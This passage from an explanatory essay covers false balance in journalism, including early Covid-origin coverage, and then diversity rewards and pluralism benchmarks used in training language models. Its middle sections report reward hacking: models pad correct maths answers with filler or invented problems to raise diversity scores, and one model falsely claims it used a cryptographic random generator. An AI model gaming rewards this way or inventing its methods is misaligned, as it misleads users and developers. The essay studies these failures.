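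Early coverage of the origin of Covid-19 is a good test of this objection. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. Senator Tom Cotton had suggested that it might have come from a laboratory in Wuhan, and that same month the *Washington Post* called this a conspiracy theory that had already been debunked in a headline. Neither the scientists nor the newspaper was applying the BBC's rule, so the episode tests the general idea of due weight, not the BBC's performance.

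Scientists did know by then that 27 of the first 41 hospital patients described in *The Lancet* had been to a market in Wuhan that sold live animals, and that the virus was about 96 percent identical to one found in bats. In March, Kristian Andersen and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that the virus's genome showed it had not been deliberately manipulated. This was a good reason to give very little weight to claims that someone had built it as a weapon.

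But nobody had found an infected animal that could have started the outbreak, and the earliest of the 41 patients had no known link to the market. The Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses, and no independent investigators had examined its records. A laboratory can accidentally release a natural virus that its staff have collected, so evidence against deliberate engineering is not evidence against an accident. A journalist had to confuse the two to treat the matter as closed. Andersen and colleagues considered laboratory scenarios implausible, but they wrote that more data could shift the balance of evidence.

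Journalists also had reason to be careful about treating the letter as 27 independent opinions. Peter Daszak, who helped organise it, led an organisation that had funded research at the Wuhan institute. *The Lancet* did not publish a fuller statement of his interests until 2021.

In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that both a natural origin and a laboratory accident remained viable. The *Washington Post* corrected its headline that month, removing "conspiracy theory" and "debunked". Later studies of where the first patients lived strengthened the case for the market. In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but said it could not rule out a laboratory accident without information that China had not provided.

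The scientists who favoured a natural origin in 2020 may therefore turn out to be right. The headline was still a mistake, because it presented an idea as disproved when nobody had been able to investigate it properly. Equal time would have been a poor remedy, since it would have given the weapon theory as much room as the evidence against it.

In 2020, a rule that measured weight by counting prominent experts would have favoured treating the question as settled. Gerken's version would have done better if reporters had followed it carefully, because they would have had to explain what the evidence was and could then have noticed that most of it concerned engineering. But that would have required general reporters to question a letter from leading scientists during an emergency, which is a lot to ask.

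### Two errors and one threshold

The Lawson interview and the *Washington Post* headline are examples of opposite errors.

| | Opening a settled question | Closing an open question |
|---|---|---|
| What the audience wrongly concludes | Experts are divided | Experts have ruled a possibility out |
| Example | Listeners hear a false temperature claim as one side of an argument | Readers learn that an untested idea has been debunked |
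| How an editor can prevent it | Give dissenters less room and challenge them more | Demand more evidence before dismissing dissenters |
| Risk of that remedy | Shutting out a dissenter who is right | Promoting a dissenter who is wrong |

Editors have to judge whether a question is settled from signs such as scientific reviews and the share of experts who accept an answer, and they have to decide how strong those signs must be. In an invented set of 100 questions, half settled and half open, an editor who treats a question as settled once 80 percent of experts agree might mistake 5 settled questions for open ones and 15 open questions for settled ones. Raising the threshold to 95 percent might reduce the open questions mistaken for settled to 3, but it would increase the settled questions mistaken for open to 20, because some settled questions have less than 95 percent agreement.

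The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Let *p* be the probability that a question is really settled, *C* the harm from closing an open question, and *O* the harm from opening a settled one. Treating the question as settled risks an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and treating it as open risks *p* × *O*. The first is smaller when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *O*)

If closing a question wrongly does nine times as much harm as opening one wrongly, the editor should be at least 90 percent sure before treating it as settled. If it does only three times as much harm, 75 percent is enough. False balance about a vaccine could discourage parents from protecting their children, which raises *O* and lowers the threshold. Dismissing a possible drug side effect that nobody has studied could delay research that would reveal the danger, which raises *C* and the threshold.

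Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. How much evidence we should demand before accepting a claim depends partly on the consequences of being wrong. Schipani's *Journalism and Public Trust in Science* applies the idea to journalists and compares reporting on Covid-19 with reporting on tobacco. Schipani argues that the public sees scientists as sources of indisputable facts and considers them trustworthy only when they agree. If so, journalists will be tempted to present a provisional agreement as final, and audiences may lose trust in the scientists when that agreement changes.

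A developer who switches off a diversity reward on settled questions has to set a similar threshold. If it is too high, the model earns a reward for disputing established facts, and if it is too low, the model learns to give the same answer to questions that researchers are still investigating.

Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, while better information can reduce both. An editor who understands the studies can tell an agreement based on decades of measurements from one that formed in a few weeks, even if the same share of experts supports each. More precise wording also helps. In February 2020 a reporter could have written that most virologists thought the virus came from animals, that its genome showed no sign of engineering, and that nobody had yet investigated whether a laboratory accident was possible. The newspaper would not have needed to correct this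 fifteen months later.

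## Language models trained with a diversity reward

The newspaper and BBC cases are only analogies for what a diversity reward might do to a language model. Since 2025, researchers have trained models with such rewards and published examples of the models' output. Some models solved a mathematics problem correctly and then added irrelevant text, because it made their answers differ from one another. Other models, trained with a better-designed reward, found more varied solutions and became more accurate.

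Most of these experiments use a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares several answers to the same request, often eight, and reinforces those with above-average rewards for the group. If the reward measures only quality, the model's answers tend to become less varied, because training keeps reinforcing whichever good answer the model already gives most often.

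*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this narrowing in an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model. On a test of novelty, the model initially gave an average of 5.28 answers with different meanings per request. The average fell to 2.08 after training that used 10,000 requests from chatbot users and rewarded only quality. Developers add a diversity reward to prevent this.

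### New phrases or new methods

Li and colleagues compared two ways of measuring how much an answer differs from the rest of its group. One, the 4-gram reward, measures this as the share of the answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer in the group.

The semantic-cluster reward, the core of a method called DARLING, measures differences in meaning. A small trained model classifies pairs of answers as equivalent or not, and equivalent answers share a cluster. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that fall into different clusters. For example, if two of four jokes about programming both play on the double meaning of "bug", each differs from two of the other three and scores 2/3. The remaining two jokes differ from all the others and score 1.

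For mathematics, the small model judged whether two solutions used different strategies, such as algebra and geometry, or differed in a crucial step. It matched a larger language model's judgments in 89 percent of 200 test cases. With either measure, the program multiplied an answer's diversity score by its quality score, which was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A model can easily raise the 4-gram reward by padding its answers. For example, a correct solution with 200 four-word sequences, half of which also appear in other solutions, has a reward of 0.5. If the model adds 200 sequences of filler that no other solution contains, 300 of the 400 are unique and the reward rises to 0.75, although the mathematics is the same.

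Li and colleagues found that the model often did something like this, writing text in a different language or commenting on how difficult the problem was. In one example, the model gives its final answer, 8, then lists the tough parts, describes the lessons learned and rates the problem's difficulty. "For the AMC 8 level, I think I'm ready for similar 3D geometry problems," it writes, referring to an American competition for school students.

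On ordinary chatbot requests, the damage was harder to see because a language model acting as judge preferred the two trained models' answers to a standard set of answers at similar rates, 54 percent for the 4-gram reward and 55 percent for clusters. But the 4-gram model had gained more variety in wording than in meaning. It gave only 3.59 answers with different meanings per request, compared with 5.49 for the cluster model.

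### Pass@1 and pass@128

Li and colleagues tested the mathematics models on pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is correct. A model that tries several approaches can do well on pass@128 even if most of them fail.

To estimate these, they had each model attempt every problem 256 times. If *c* of *n* attempts are correct, the estimate for *k* attempts is

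pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the probability that a random selection of *k* attempts contains no correct one. If a model solves a problem only twice in 256 attempts, its pass@1 is 0.8 percent, but its pass@128 is 75 percent.

The table gives the averages over four competitions for a model with 4 billion parameters.

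| Reward used in training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.32 | 50.17 |
| Correctness only | 23.40 | 53.42 |
| Correctness × new 4-grams | 22.49 | 54.46 |
| Correctness × different clusters | 26.91 | 61.04 |

Compared with training for correctness alone, the 4-gram reward slightly lowered pass@1 and slightly raised pass@128. The rise is doubtful because it comes from an average that gives four competitions equal weight, though three have only 30 problems each and the fourth, OlympiadBench, has 675. On OlympiadBench, the 4-gram reward lowered pass@128 from 70.37 to 67.47. If every problem counts equally, pass@128 falls from 67.7 to 65.4 with the 4-gram reward and rises to 72.3 with the cluster reward.

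A higher pass@128 does not always mean better reasoning, either. Answers in the AIME, one of the 30-problem competitions, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 12 percent chance of producing the right answer within 128 attempts for each problem. Pass@1 is an important check because guessing rarely raises it.

### Correct answers followed by random text

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) encountered padding with a different reward in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. Their method, DQO, uses embeddings to measure the variety of a whole group of answers and adds this measure to the quality reward. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, and at first the quality reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

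The model began to give the correct answer and then continue with random or irrelevant text. In one example, it correctly answers that Gretchen has 110 coins, then adds an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five and starts to solve it. The correctness program checked only the answer about the coins, while the diversity measure covered the whole response.

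Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the response and the problem, so that text on an unrelated subject would receive little reward. The model then padded its answers with text on a related subject. In one answer, it correctly calculates that Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to five hours, then continues, "Bobby's dog is on a diet," and invents a muddled problem about how long Bobby walks the dog. The new text resembles the prompt because it reuses the name Bobby and the style of a school problem, but it adds nothing to the solution.

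They had more success with a reward model, a language model trained to score the quality of a whole response. They report that the padding did not occur with this score, because irrelevant text could now lower an answer's reward. They acknowledge that this solution has a drawback, since many developers of reasoning models prefer to check only the final answer. That check is simple and effective, while a reward model can score a long solution incorrectly.

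With the reward model, DQO barely changed accuracy on a single attempt (76.3 percent, compared with 76.8 without the diversity term), but it raised the chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts from 87.9 to 91.2 percent. Chen and colleagues also tested a rival method that favours low-probability answers. It raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.32 to 0.86, but the chance of a correct answer in ten attempts fell to 80.4 percent.

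### Two favourite cities

The choice of formula also affects what kind of variety a model produces. Chen and colleagues showed this by training models to recommend a city to visit and give a reason, then asking each model for 100 recommendations.

| Training reward | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Quality + average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
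| Quality + determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven other cities 1 each |

Average distance is the mean difference between the embeddings of every pair of answers. Rewarding it ended Tokyo's dominance, but two cities still made up 85 percent of the recommendations. Rewarding the determinant, which measures how many independent directions the answers cover, produced eleven cities, with the top two making up 67 percent of the recommendations.

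The improvement is smaller than it looks from the number of cities. Budapest makes up 45 percent of the last model's answers, nearly as much as New Orleans does for the average-distance model, and seven of the eleven cities appear only once. The Hill-Shannon diversity score, which accounts for these unequal shares, rises from 1.14 to 3.03 with average distance and to 4.56 with the determinant. The results come from one trained model per reward, so training again might favour other cities or produce a different split.

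### The geometry of four answers

We can see why the two rewards differ by treating each embedding as an arrow of length 1. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The distance between two answers is 1 minus this cosine, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

Four answers form six pairs. If the arrows for two answers point one way and the arrows for the other two point the opposite way, two pairs have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 2, so the average is 8/6, or 1.33. If all four arrows are at right angles, every pair has a distance of 1, so the average is 1. Average distance therefore gives a higher score to two opposite answers, each given twice, than to four independent ones.

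The determinant reward starts with a table, *L*, of the cosines between all the answers. Chen and colleagues add the identity matrix *I*, which increases each number on the table's diagonal by one, and take the determinant, det(*L* + *I*). For four answers, *L* has four eigenvalues, which describe how far the arrows spread in each independent direction. The determinant equals the product of 1 + λ over these eigenvalues λ. If the arrows have length one, the eigenvalues always add up to 4.

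Four identical arrows point in one direction, so the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the determinant is 5 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 5. Arrows that point in opposite directions still lie along a single line, so their eigenvalues and determinant are the same. Four arrows at right angles have eigenvalues of 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the determinant is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.

| Four answers | Average distance | det(*L* + *I*) |
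|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.00 | 5 |
| Two opposite pairs | 1.33 | 5 |
| Spread evenly in three dimensions | 1.33 | 12.7 |
| All at right angles | 1.00 | 16 |

*Own arithmetic.*

The third row shows that average distance does not always score two poles above other arrangements. Four arrows that point to the corners of a regular pyramid average 1.33, the highest possible value and the same as two opposite pairs. The determinant is clearly higher for the pyramid.

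Embeddings of real answers to the same request seldom point in opposite directions, but a set that repeats two distant answers can still score higher than a set of four different ones. If two answers at a distance *D* from each other each appear twice, the average distance between pairs is two thirds of *D*. This is higher than the average for four different answers, each at a distance *d* from the others, whenever *D* is more than 1.5 times *d*. The two repeated answers may not look like opposites to a human reader, as with New Orleans and Asheville, which are both in the American South.

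Neither formula accounts for whether an answer is true. On a settled question, average distance would reward an even split between yes and no only if the embedding model places the two far apart. In the study that counted claims, the sentence about Claude Shannon and its denial had a similarity of 0.94. Two copies of each would have an average distance of 0.04 and a determinant of 5.5, barely more than four identical answers would have. Four unrelated texts would have a determinant close to 16. Either embedding reward may therefore encourage noise much more than false balance.

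The determinant also explains why the model in the padding experiment kept solving the problem before adding unrelated text. Chen and colleagues reward each answer according to how much the logarithm of the determinant would fall without it. Suppose three answers are identical and the fourth is unrelated to them. At the weight used in most of their experiments, the unrelated answer receives 0.69 and each of the others 0.29, a difference of 0.41 before rounding. If a correct answer receives 1, that difference is too small to make up for a mistake, so the best strategy is to solve the problem and then write something unrelated.

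Adding *I* helps keep the reward bounded. Without it, identical answers would have a determinant of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, and diversity could outweigh the rest of the reward. Chen and colleagues tested this on general instructions by adding only a tenth of *I*. Choosing a model by diversity alone would have favored the worse one, because the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.96 while the reward model's average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

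### Multiplying by quality

Researchers have tried several ways to stop a diversity reward from encouraging bad answers. DARLING multiplies diversity by quality. In a hypothetical set of eight answers to a settled question, seven correctly say yes and one says no. If the answers are clustered by position, each yes differs from one of the seven other answers and has a diversity of 1/7, while the no differs from all seven and has a diversity of 1.

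If the program adds correctness and diversity, each correct yes scores 1.14 and the incorrect no scores 1. Doubling the weight on diversity would change these scores to 1.29 and 2, so training would make the wrong answer more common. If the program multiplies correctness by diversity instead, each yes scores 0.14 and the no scores 0, whatever the weight.

In practice, Li and colleagues found that adding the two rewards worked nearly as well as multiplying them on chatbot requests, once both were on the same scale. The model trained on the sum gave 5.23 answers with different meanings per request, compared with 5.49 for multiplication, and the judge preferred its answers slightly less often. Li and colleagues chose multiplication mainly because developers do not have to balance the two rewards by hand.

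Multiplying quality by diversity does not prevent padding, because a correct answer with irrelevant text still has a quality of 1. The model trained with the 4-gram reward padded its answers even though that reward used multiplication. The cluster reward did better because irrelevant text after the answer does not change the solution's strategy. Its protection against padding therefore depends on how well the small model identifies equivalent solutions, and that model's labels differed from the reference labels in about one case in nine.

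### Paying only correct answers

In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reward diversity only when the final answer is correct. Their method, DIVER, uses two simple measures: how little an answer's wording overlaps with that of the other answers, and the share of its formulas that appear in no other answer. With their settings, the diversity bonus can add at most 0.065 to the reward of 1 for a correct answer, and its weight falls during training.

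The researchers compared this rule with giving the bonus to all answers or only to wrong ones. Both alternatives made responses much longer and sharply reduced accuracy on the tests. A length penalty stopped the growth but did not restore accuracy, so longer answers were only part of the problem.

Even such a small bonus could do this much harm because GRPO in its usual form divides the differences in reward by their spread within the group. If all eight attempts at a hard problem fail, their rewards differ only by the bonus. Suppose one wrong answer earns a slightly larger bonus than the other seven, which all earn the same. After the division, training reinforces that answer exactly as strongly as it would a single correct answer among seven wrong ones, so the model would learn from the hardest problems to give unusual answers.

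Giving the bonus only to correct answers removes this effect on problems that the model always gets wrong. But on problems that it always gets right, the answers' rewards again differ only by the bonus. The model can increase the bonus with unusual wording or an unnecessary formula, because the program checks only whether the final answer is correct.

Hu and colleagues checked for this kind of damage by having another language model rank solutions by completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency. DIVER's solutions came first in 76.4 percent of cases. That is good evidence against heavy padding, although the language model used as judge may have favoured a particular style.

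They also present a theorem that their diversity reward cannot change which behaviour is optimal, but a simple example contradicts it. A model that always gives the same correct solution is optimal if only correctness counts, but with the diversity reward it earns less than a model that alternates between two correct solutions. The theorem adapts an older result that requires the bonuses to cancel out by the end of each answer, but here the bonus for the finished answer remains. The protection comes from the rule about correct answers instead.

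### A quality gate with penalties

Most requests to a chatbot have no final answer that a program can check. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a method for these requests. MoDA combines a quality gate with several penalties. It prompts the model to answer as one of six numbered roles ("You are role 1") and rewards each role for differing from the others. The roles have no personalities, so the model has to develop the differences during training.

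To set the gate, a reward model scores five answers that the original model gave to the same request. The threshold is

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

where the developer chooses α. If the lowest score is 2, the average 5 and the highest 8, an α of 0.5 gives a threshold of 3.5. A new answer that scores 3.5 or more can earn the diversity reward, even if it is worse than the original model's average answer. A separate quality reward still favours better answers.

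MoDA's diversity reward is an answer's distance from the most similar other answer in the group. Average distance favours answers split between two poles, but under MoDA two opposite pairs of identical answers would earn no diversity reward, because each answer has an exact copy. MoDA also subtracts points for excessive length, for switching language, and for faulty formatting or mentioning the role.

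These penalties are still needed alongside the gate. *Forty Shades of Blue* notes that without the language penalty, the model sometimes mixed languages and quality fell. Removing the quality controls was worse, because the version with only the diversity reward gave the most varied answers but its accuracy collapsed when it answered in the numbered roles. Adding the quality and diversity scores together also worked poorly, since a low weight on diversity produced little variety and higher weights reduced accuracy.

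The method's most appealing result is on a request for a shade of blue. Over 100 tries, the model trained with MoDA named 40 different shades, while the original model, Qwen3-8B, named 18. All of them can be good answers, so a diversity reward makes sense for this kind of request.

When the MoDA model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the average distance between its answers to a set of open-ended requests rose from 0.136 to 0.909, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.09. In their study of chatbot uniformity, Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of around 0.1 for answers to unrelated requests. The two studies measured similarity in different set-ups, but the figures suggest that some of MoDA's answers had little to do with the request.

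On a collection of requests that call for varied answers, MoDA's average quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39 when the model reasoned first. Quality fell less, from 3.93 to 3.71, when the task was to propose scientific hypotheses, while the average distance between answers rose from 0.164 to 0.875. Large differences between answers are less suspicious on this task because several different hypotheses can fit the same data.

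### When a diversity reward improves accuracy

Despite these problems, a diversity reward can make a model better at finding the right answer. The table compares three methods that use a diversity reward against similar training without one.

| Method | Accuracy on one attempt | At least one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DARLING, competition mathematics | 23.4 → 26.9 | 53.4 → 61.0 (128 attempts) |
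| DIVER, six sets of mathematics problems | 40.7 → 43.1 | 67.6 → 70.5 (32 attempts) |
| DQO, school mathematics | 76.8 → 76.3 | 87.9 → 91.2 (10 attempts) |

*Percentages. The methods used different models and problems, so the rows do not show which is best.*

DARLING also improved a larger model with 14 billion parameters, raising pass@128 by 10.2 points. Li and colleagues report a pass@1 gain of 1.9 points, but the scores they list for the four competitions imply a gain of 3.9. DIVER also raised the average score on tests outside mathematics from 55.2 to 58.8 percent, although training used only mathematics problems.

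Variety probably helps because a model that tries several methods may find one that works, which training can then make more common. If the model makes eight attempts with the same failing method, there is no correct answer to reinforce. This is a benefit of epistemic variety, because the attempts differ in their reasoning and a checker can identify the ones that work.

Hu and colleagues tested this explanation without rewarding diversity. They had a model write twice as many answers as needed, then trained one copy on the most varied half and another on the least varied half. The copy trained on the most varied answers had fewer training problems on which all its attempts failed. It also scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics tests and 2.6 points higher on other subjects.

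MoDA's accuracy figures are harder to interpret. After training, Qwen3-8B's average on seven general tests without written reasoning rose from 62.9 to 73.2 percent. About five sixths of that gain came from two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. The original model did much better on both when it could write out its reasoning first, so it already had much of the knowledge it needed. Training may mainly have changed how it answered multiple-choice questions. With written reasoning, the average rose by only one point, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90.3 to 83.9 percent.

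These tests also measured the model without its numbered roles, while the diversity figures come from answers in those roles. So a user who asks for six varied answers may not get the accuracy measured in the tests.

DARLING's effect also depends on the training material. *Forty Shades of Blue* retrained Qwen3-8B with DARLING as a comparison. Training on MoDA's mixture of requests lowered the average on the seven tests from 62.9 to 57.9 percent, while training on chatbot requests like those in the original study left it almost unchanged at 62.7. Researchers often get better results from their own method than from a competitor's, so this is weak evidence against DARLING. It is still a reason not to assume that DARLING's success in mathematics will carry over to other subjects.

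### False answers that pass for good ones

A reward model usually gives some credit to a well-written false answer, whereas a mathematics checker gives none to a wrong one. That partial credit could be enough for a diversity reward to produce false balance.

Suppose a developer uses DARLING's formula on a settled question. The reward model gives true answers a quality of *t* and false answers a quality of *f*. A share *s* of the language model's answers are false. If the true answers form one cluster and the false ones another, a true answer has a diversity of about *s*, because it differs only from the false ones, and a false answer has a diversity of about 1 − *s*. The formula multiplies quality by diversity, so a true answer earns a reward of about *t* × *s* and a false one about *f* × (1 − *s*).

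When false answers are rare, they earn more and training makes them more common. As they spread, their advantage shrinks, until the two rewards are equal at

*s* = *f* / (*t* + *f*)

If the reward model gives a false answer two thirds the quality score of a true one, the language model would end up giving false answers 40 percent of the time. If the reward model cannot distinguish the two, the language model would give each half the time. It would stop giving false answers only if they scored zero, as they do in mathematics.

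This calculation leaves out other parts of training that could make false answers less common. The true answers might also cite different evidence. A good classifier would then put them in separate clusters, so they would receive a larger diversity reward and false answers would have less of an advantage. None of the four studies reports, among its main results, how often its trained model denies a settled fact across repeated answers, so these experiments don't show how close a real model would come to the predicted share.

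Li and colleagues give an example in which more varied answers came with a dubious claim. They asked a model to pick a number between 1 and 100. Before DARLING training, it picked 53 four times. Afterwards, it picked 53, 73, 67 and 53, and in three of the four answers it claimed to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator. The model was only writing text, so it almost certainly invented this explanation. Although the new numbers are harmless, the explanation could mislead a user who needs a random number for a security code.

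MoDA shows a similar weakness when someone asks for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books. The original model gives *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. MoDA gives six different titles, including *The Great Gatsby*, but also *The Night Fire*, a popular crime novel that does not regularly appear on such lists. Four of the six titles contain "night", counting the "Midnight" in *The Midnight Library*. The reward for differing from the nearest answer did not remove this repetition, and MoDA followed the condition about top lists less closely.

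*Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges that variety is unsuitable for some requests, such as a question about Albert Einstein's birthday. It handles these by leaving out the numbered roles, so the model returns to giving a single standard answer. This would not be enough for a request that combines an established fact with a disputed policy, because the model would need to keep the fact constant across all six roles and vary only the arguments about what to do.

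## Scoring chatbots on the viewpoints they cover

Someone who asks a chatbot about a disputed policy usually reads only one answer. Overton pluralism is the proposal that this answer should present the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, introduced the proposal for questions that have no single established correct answer. If a model gives only one of several reasonable answers, its choice may be arbitrary or biased, and it may sway people who came for advice. Their definitions separate correct answers from reasonable ones:

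- A correct answer is one that somebody can conclusively verify, or that the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would accept.
- A reasonable answer is one with suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or one with which "significant swaths of the population" would agree. Developers may add restrictions, for example for safety.

The Overton window for a question is the set of all reasonable answers to it. An Overton-pluralistic response includes all of them and leaves out unreasonable ones.

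Under the second definition, an answer can count as reasonable because it is popular, even if the evidence doesn't support it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly defined window may lead to false balance, and they cite Boykoff and Boykoff's newspaper study. They suggest stating the support or certainty for each answer, which is close to weight-of-evidence reporting, but add that current models struggle to do this.

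### How OvertonBench counts viewpoints

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turned the proposal into a test called OvertonBench. Fifteen of its 60 questions concern political trade-offs in areas such as healthcare, climate policy and free speech. The other 45 come from a collection of questions from people around the world about subjects such as work, religion and family. The researchers chose questions that nobody could settle by recalling facts.

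They recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the national population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three questions, and about 60 people answered each one. For each question, participants wrote their own view in a sentence or two. They then read answers from eight models and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each answer represented that view. Finally, they voted on at least ten statements by other participants, saying whether they agreed with each one.

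A program grouped people whose votes followed similar patterns, and the benchmark treats each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4, which means "mostly represented". Then

coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints in the window

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

The test offers some protection against token dissent because the people who hold a view decide whether an answer covers it. A gun owner is unlikely to feel mostly represented by the words "some people disagree". Noise should fail too, since it represents nobody's view.

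Other tests use a language model as the judge. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes *PluralEval*, which extracts opinions from crowd discussions, groups them, and has a model judge which groups an answer expresses. This is much cheaper, but the model may give an answer credit for a viewpoint it mentions only in passing. On *PERSPECTRA*, a test built from arguments on 100 controversial topics, language models tended to overestimate how many viewpoints a text contains.

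### What the models scored

The eight models, none newer than spring 2025, scored between 0.35 and 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 highest. A model whose answers each satisfied exactly one group would score 0.169, which implies about six groups for a typical question. So a typical answer satisfied a little over two of them.

A weighted version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of participants who held it. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.524, and every model except DeepSeek V3 scored lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more in large groups, because people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it. Low scores may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to satisfy a large group. The unweighted score reached only 0.687 even when the researchers counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the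 eight models had covered it.

Covering more views is also different from seeming neutral. A bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most views. On the 15 political questions, readers in an earlier study tended to see models with higher coverage as more politically slanted, but the correlation was only −0.41 across seven models and could easily be due to chance.

Collecting human ratings is slow, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how each participant would rate an answer to the political questions. They report an average correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated rankings of the models. But they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so the other seven scores in each comparison were still human. If we rank all eight models by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Most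 of that drop comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came seventh in the human ranking and first in Gemini's. The scores are close together, so small errors can reorder the models, but a developer who trained a model to score well with Gemini as the judge would also be optimising for those errors.

### A question of value

One of the benchmark's questions is whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights. The participants' votes revealed six viewpoints. About 61 percent of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5 percent accepted some regulation but affirmed gun rights.

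An answer that represents only those two groups has a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. Each further group it represents adds 0.17, however small the group. On the weighted version, the same answer scores about 0.66, because the two groups make up about two thirds of the participants.

Rewarding coverage makes sense here because no study could show that one of the six groups is simply right, and a reader who learns why others disagree is better informed. But the measurement is weak. Five percent of 60 people is three, so whether an answer counts as covering the mixed position may depend on one rater's mood.

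### A settled question

Suppose someone adds a question on whether human activity is the main cause of recent warming. In an invented sample of 60 people, 42 say yes, 12 say the causes are mainly natural, and 6 say scientists are too divided to know. The voting would produce three groups, as it produced six on gun control.

A model could give at least three kinds of answer. It could answer yes and explain the evidence. It could answer yes, report the other two views and explain why scientists reject them. Or it could present all three views as positions in a continuing debate. The table is based on the assumption that people rate an answer below 4 if it rebuts their view.

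| Answer | Coverage, three-view window | Weighted coverage, three-view window | Coverage, window of "yes" only | Validity, window of "yes" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, with evidence | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes, with the other views rebutted | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Three views in a debate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

*Own arithmetic from invented figures. Validity here counts every view that an answer mentions.*

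If the window includes all three views, an answer with false balance earns the full score. An answer that reports and rebuts the mistaken views scores no higher than one that leaves them out, because the people who hold them still don't feel represented. A model in training could raise its score by softening each rebuttal until those people felt represented. Letting people judge whether an answer represents them works well for gun control, but on this question it gives people who are wrong about the climate a say in how the answer treats the evidence.

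Weighting by public support reduces the gain from false balance from 0.67 to 0.30. The weights reflect the beliefs of the public, not those of climate scientists. If the weights came from climate scientists and 97 percent of them said yes, the gain would be 0.03.

Narrowing the window to "yes" removes the incentive altogether, since all three answers then score 1. But coverage would still not penalise the debate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a system can look more pluralistic just by generating more views, including unsupported ones. It therefore pairs coverage with validity:

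validity = supported views in the answer / all views in the answer

This penalises the debate, but it can penalise the rebuttal just as much. To avoid penalising the rebuttal, the judge would have to distinguish reporting a view from presenting it as credible.

The score therefore depends on which answers count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues' clause about popularity would probably admit the mistaken views, since the four in ten Americans in the Fox News poll who did not name a human influence on the climate are a significant swath of the population. Their clause about evidence protects less than it seems to, because someone can always say that a finding has not been conclusively verified, much as the CDC did about vaccines and autism.

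A developer could follow the proposal's original purpose more closely by first checking whether a question has an established correct answer, and building a window only if it doesn't. But someone would have to supply that answer, which raises the same problem of authority as the CDC's page.

OvertonBench avoids the problem by using subjective questions, so its scores don't show how models handle settled ones. Policy questions can still involve factual disagreement. On a question about carbon emissions, OpenAI's o4-mini represented only the majority who favoured regulation, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick represented a minority who wanted to balance regulation against the economy. If enough participants had opposed regulation because they thought the warming was natural, they could have formed their own group, and a model would have had to satisfy them to achieve full coverage.

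### Training a model to cover more views

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) trained small models to raise this kind of score. Its method adapts GRPO, the technique behind most of the diversity rewards described earlier.

The reference views come from ValuePrism, a collection of 218,000 social situations with machine-written perspectives that people later reviewed. The researchers removed duplicates, then had a language model add perspectives until every situation had at least five. That minimum may suit a moral dilemma, but on a settled question it could force the reference set to include denial unless the program counted different lines of evidence as separate perspectives.

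The model lists its perspectives and then summarises them for the user. Its reward has three parts:

- Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that match one in the model's list. A small trained model measures similarity, and each item can match only one reference.
- Uniqueness is the number of distinct perspectives in the list divided by the length of the list.
- A small bonus goes to answers in the right format.

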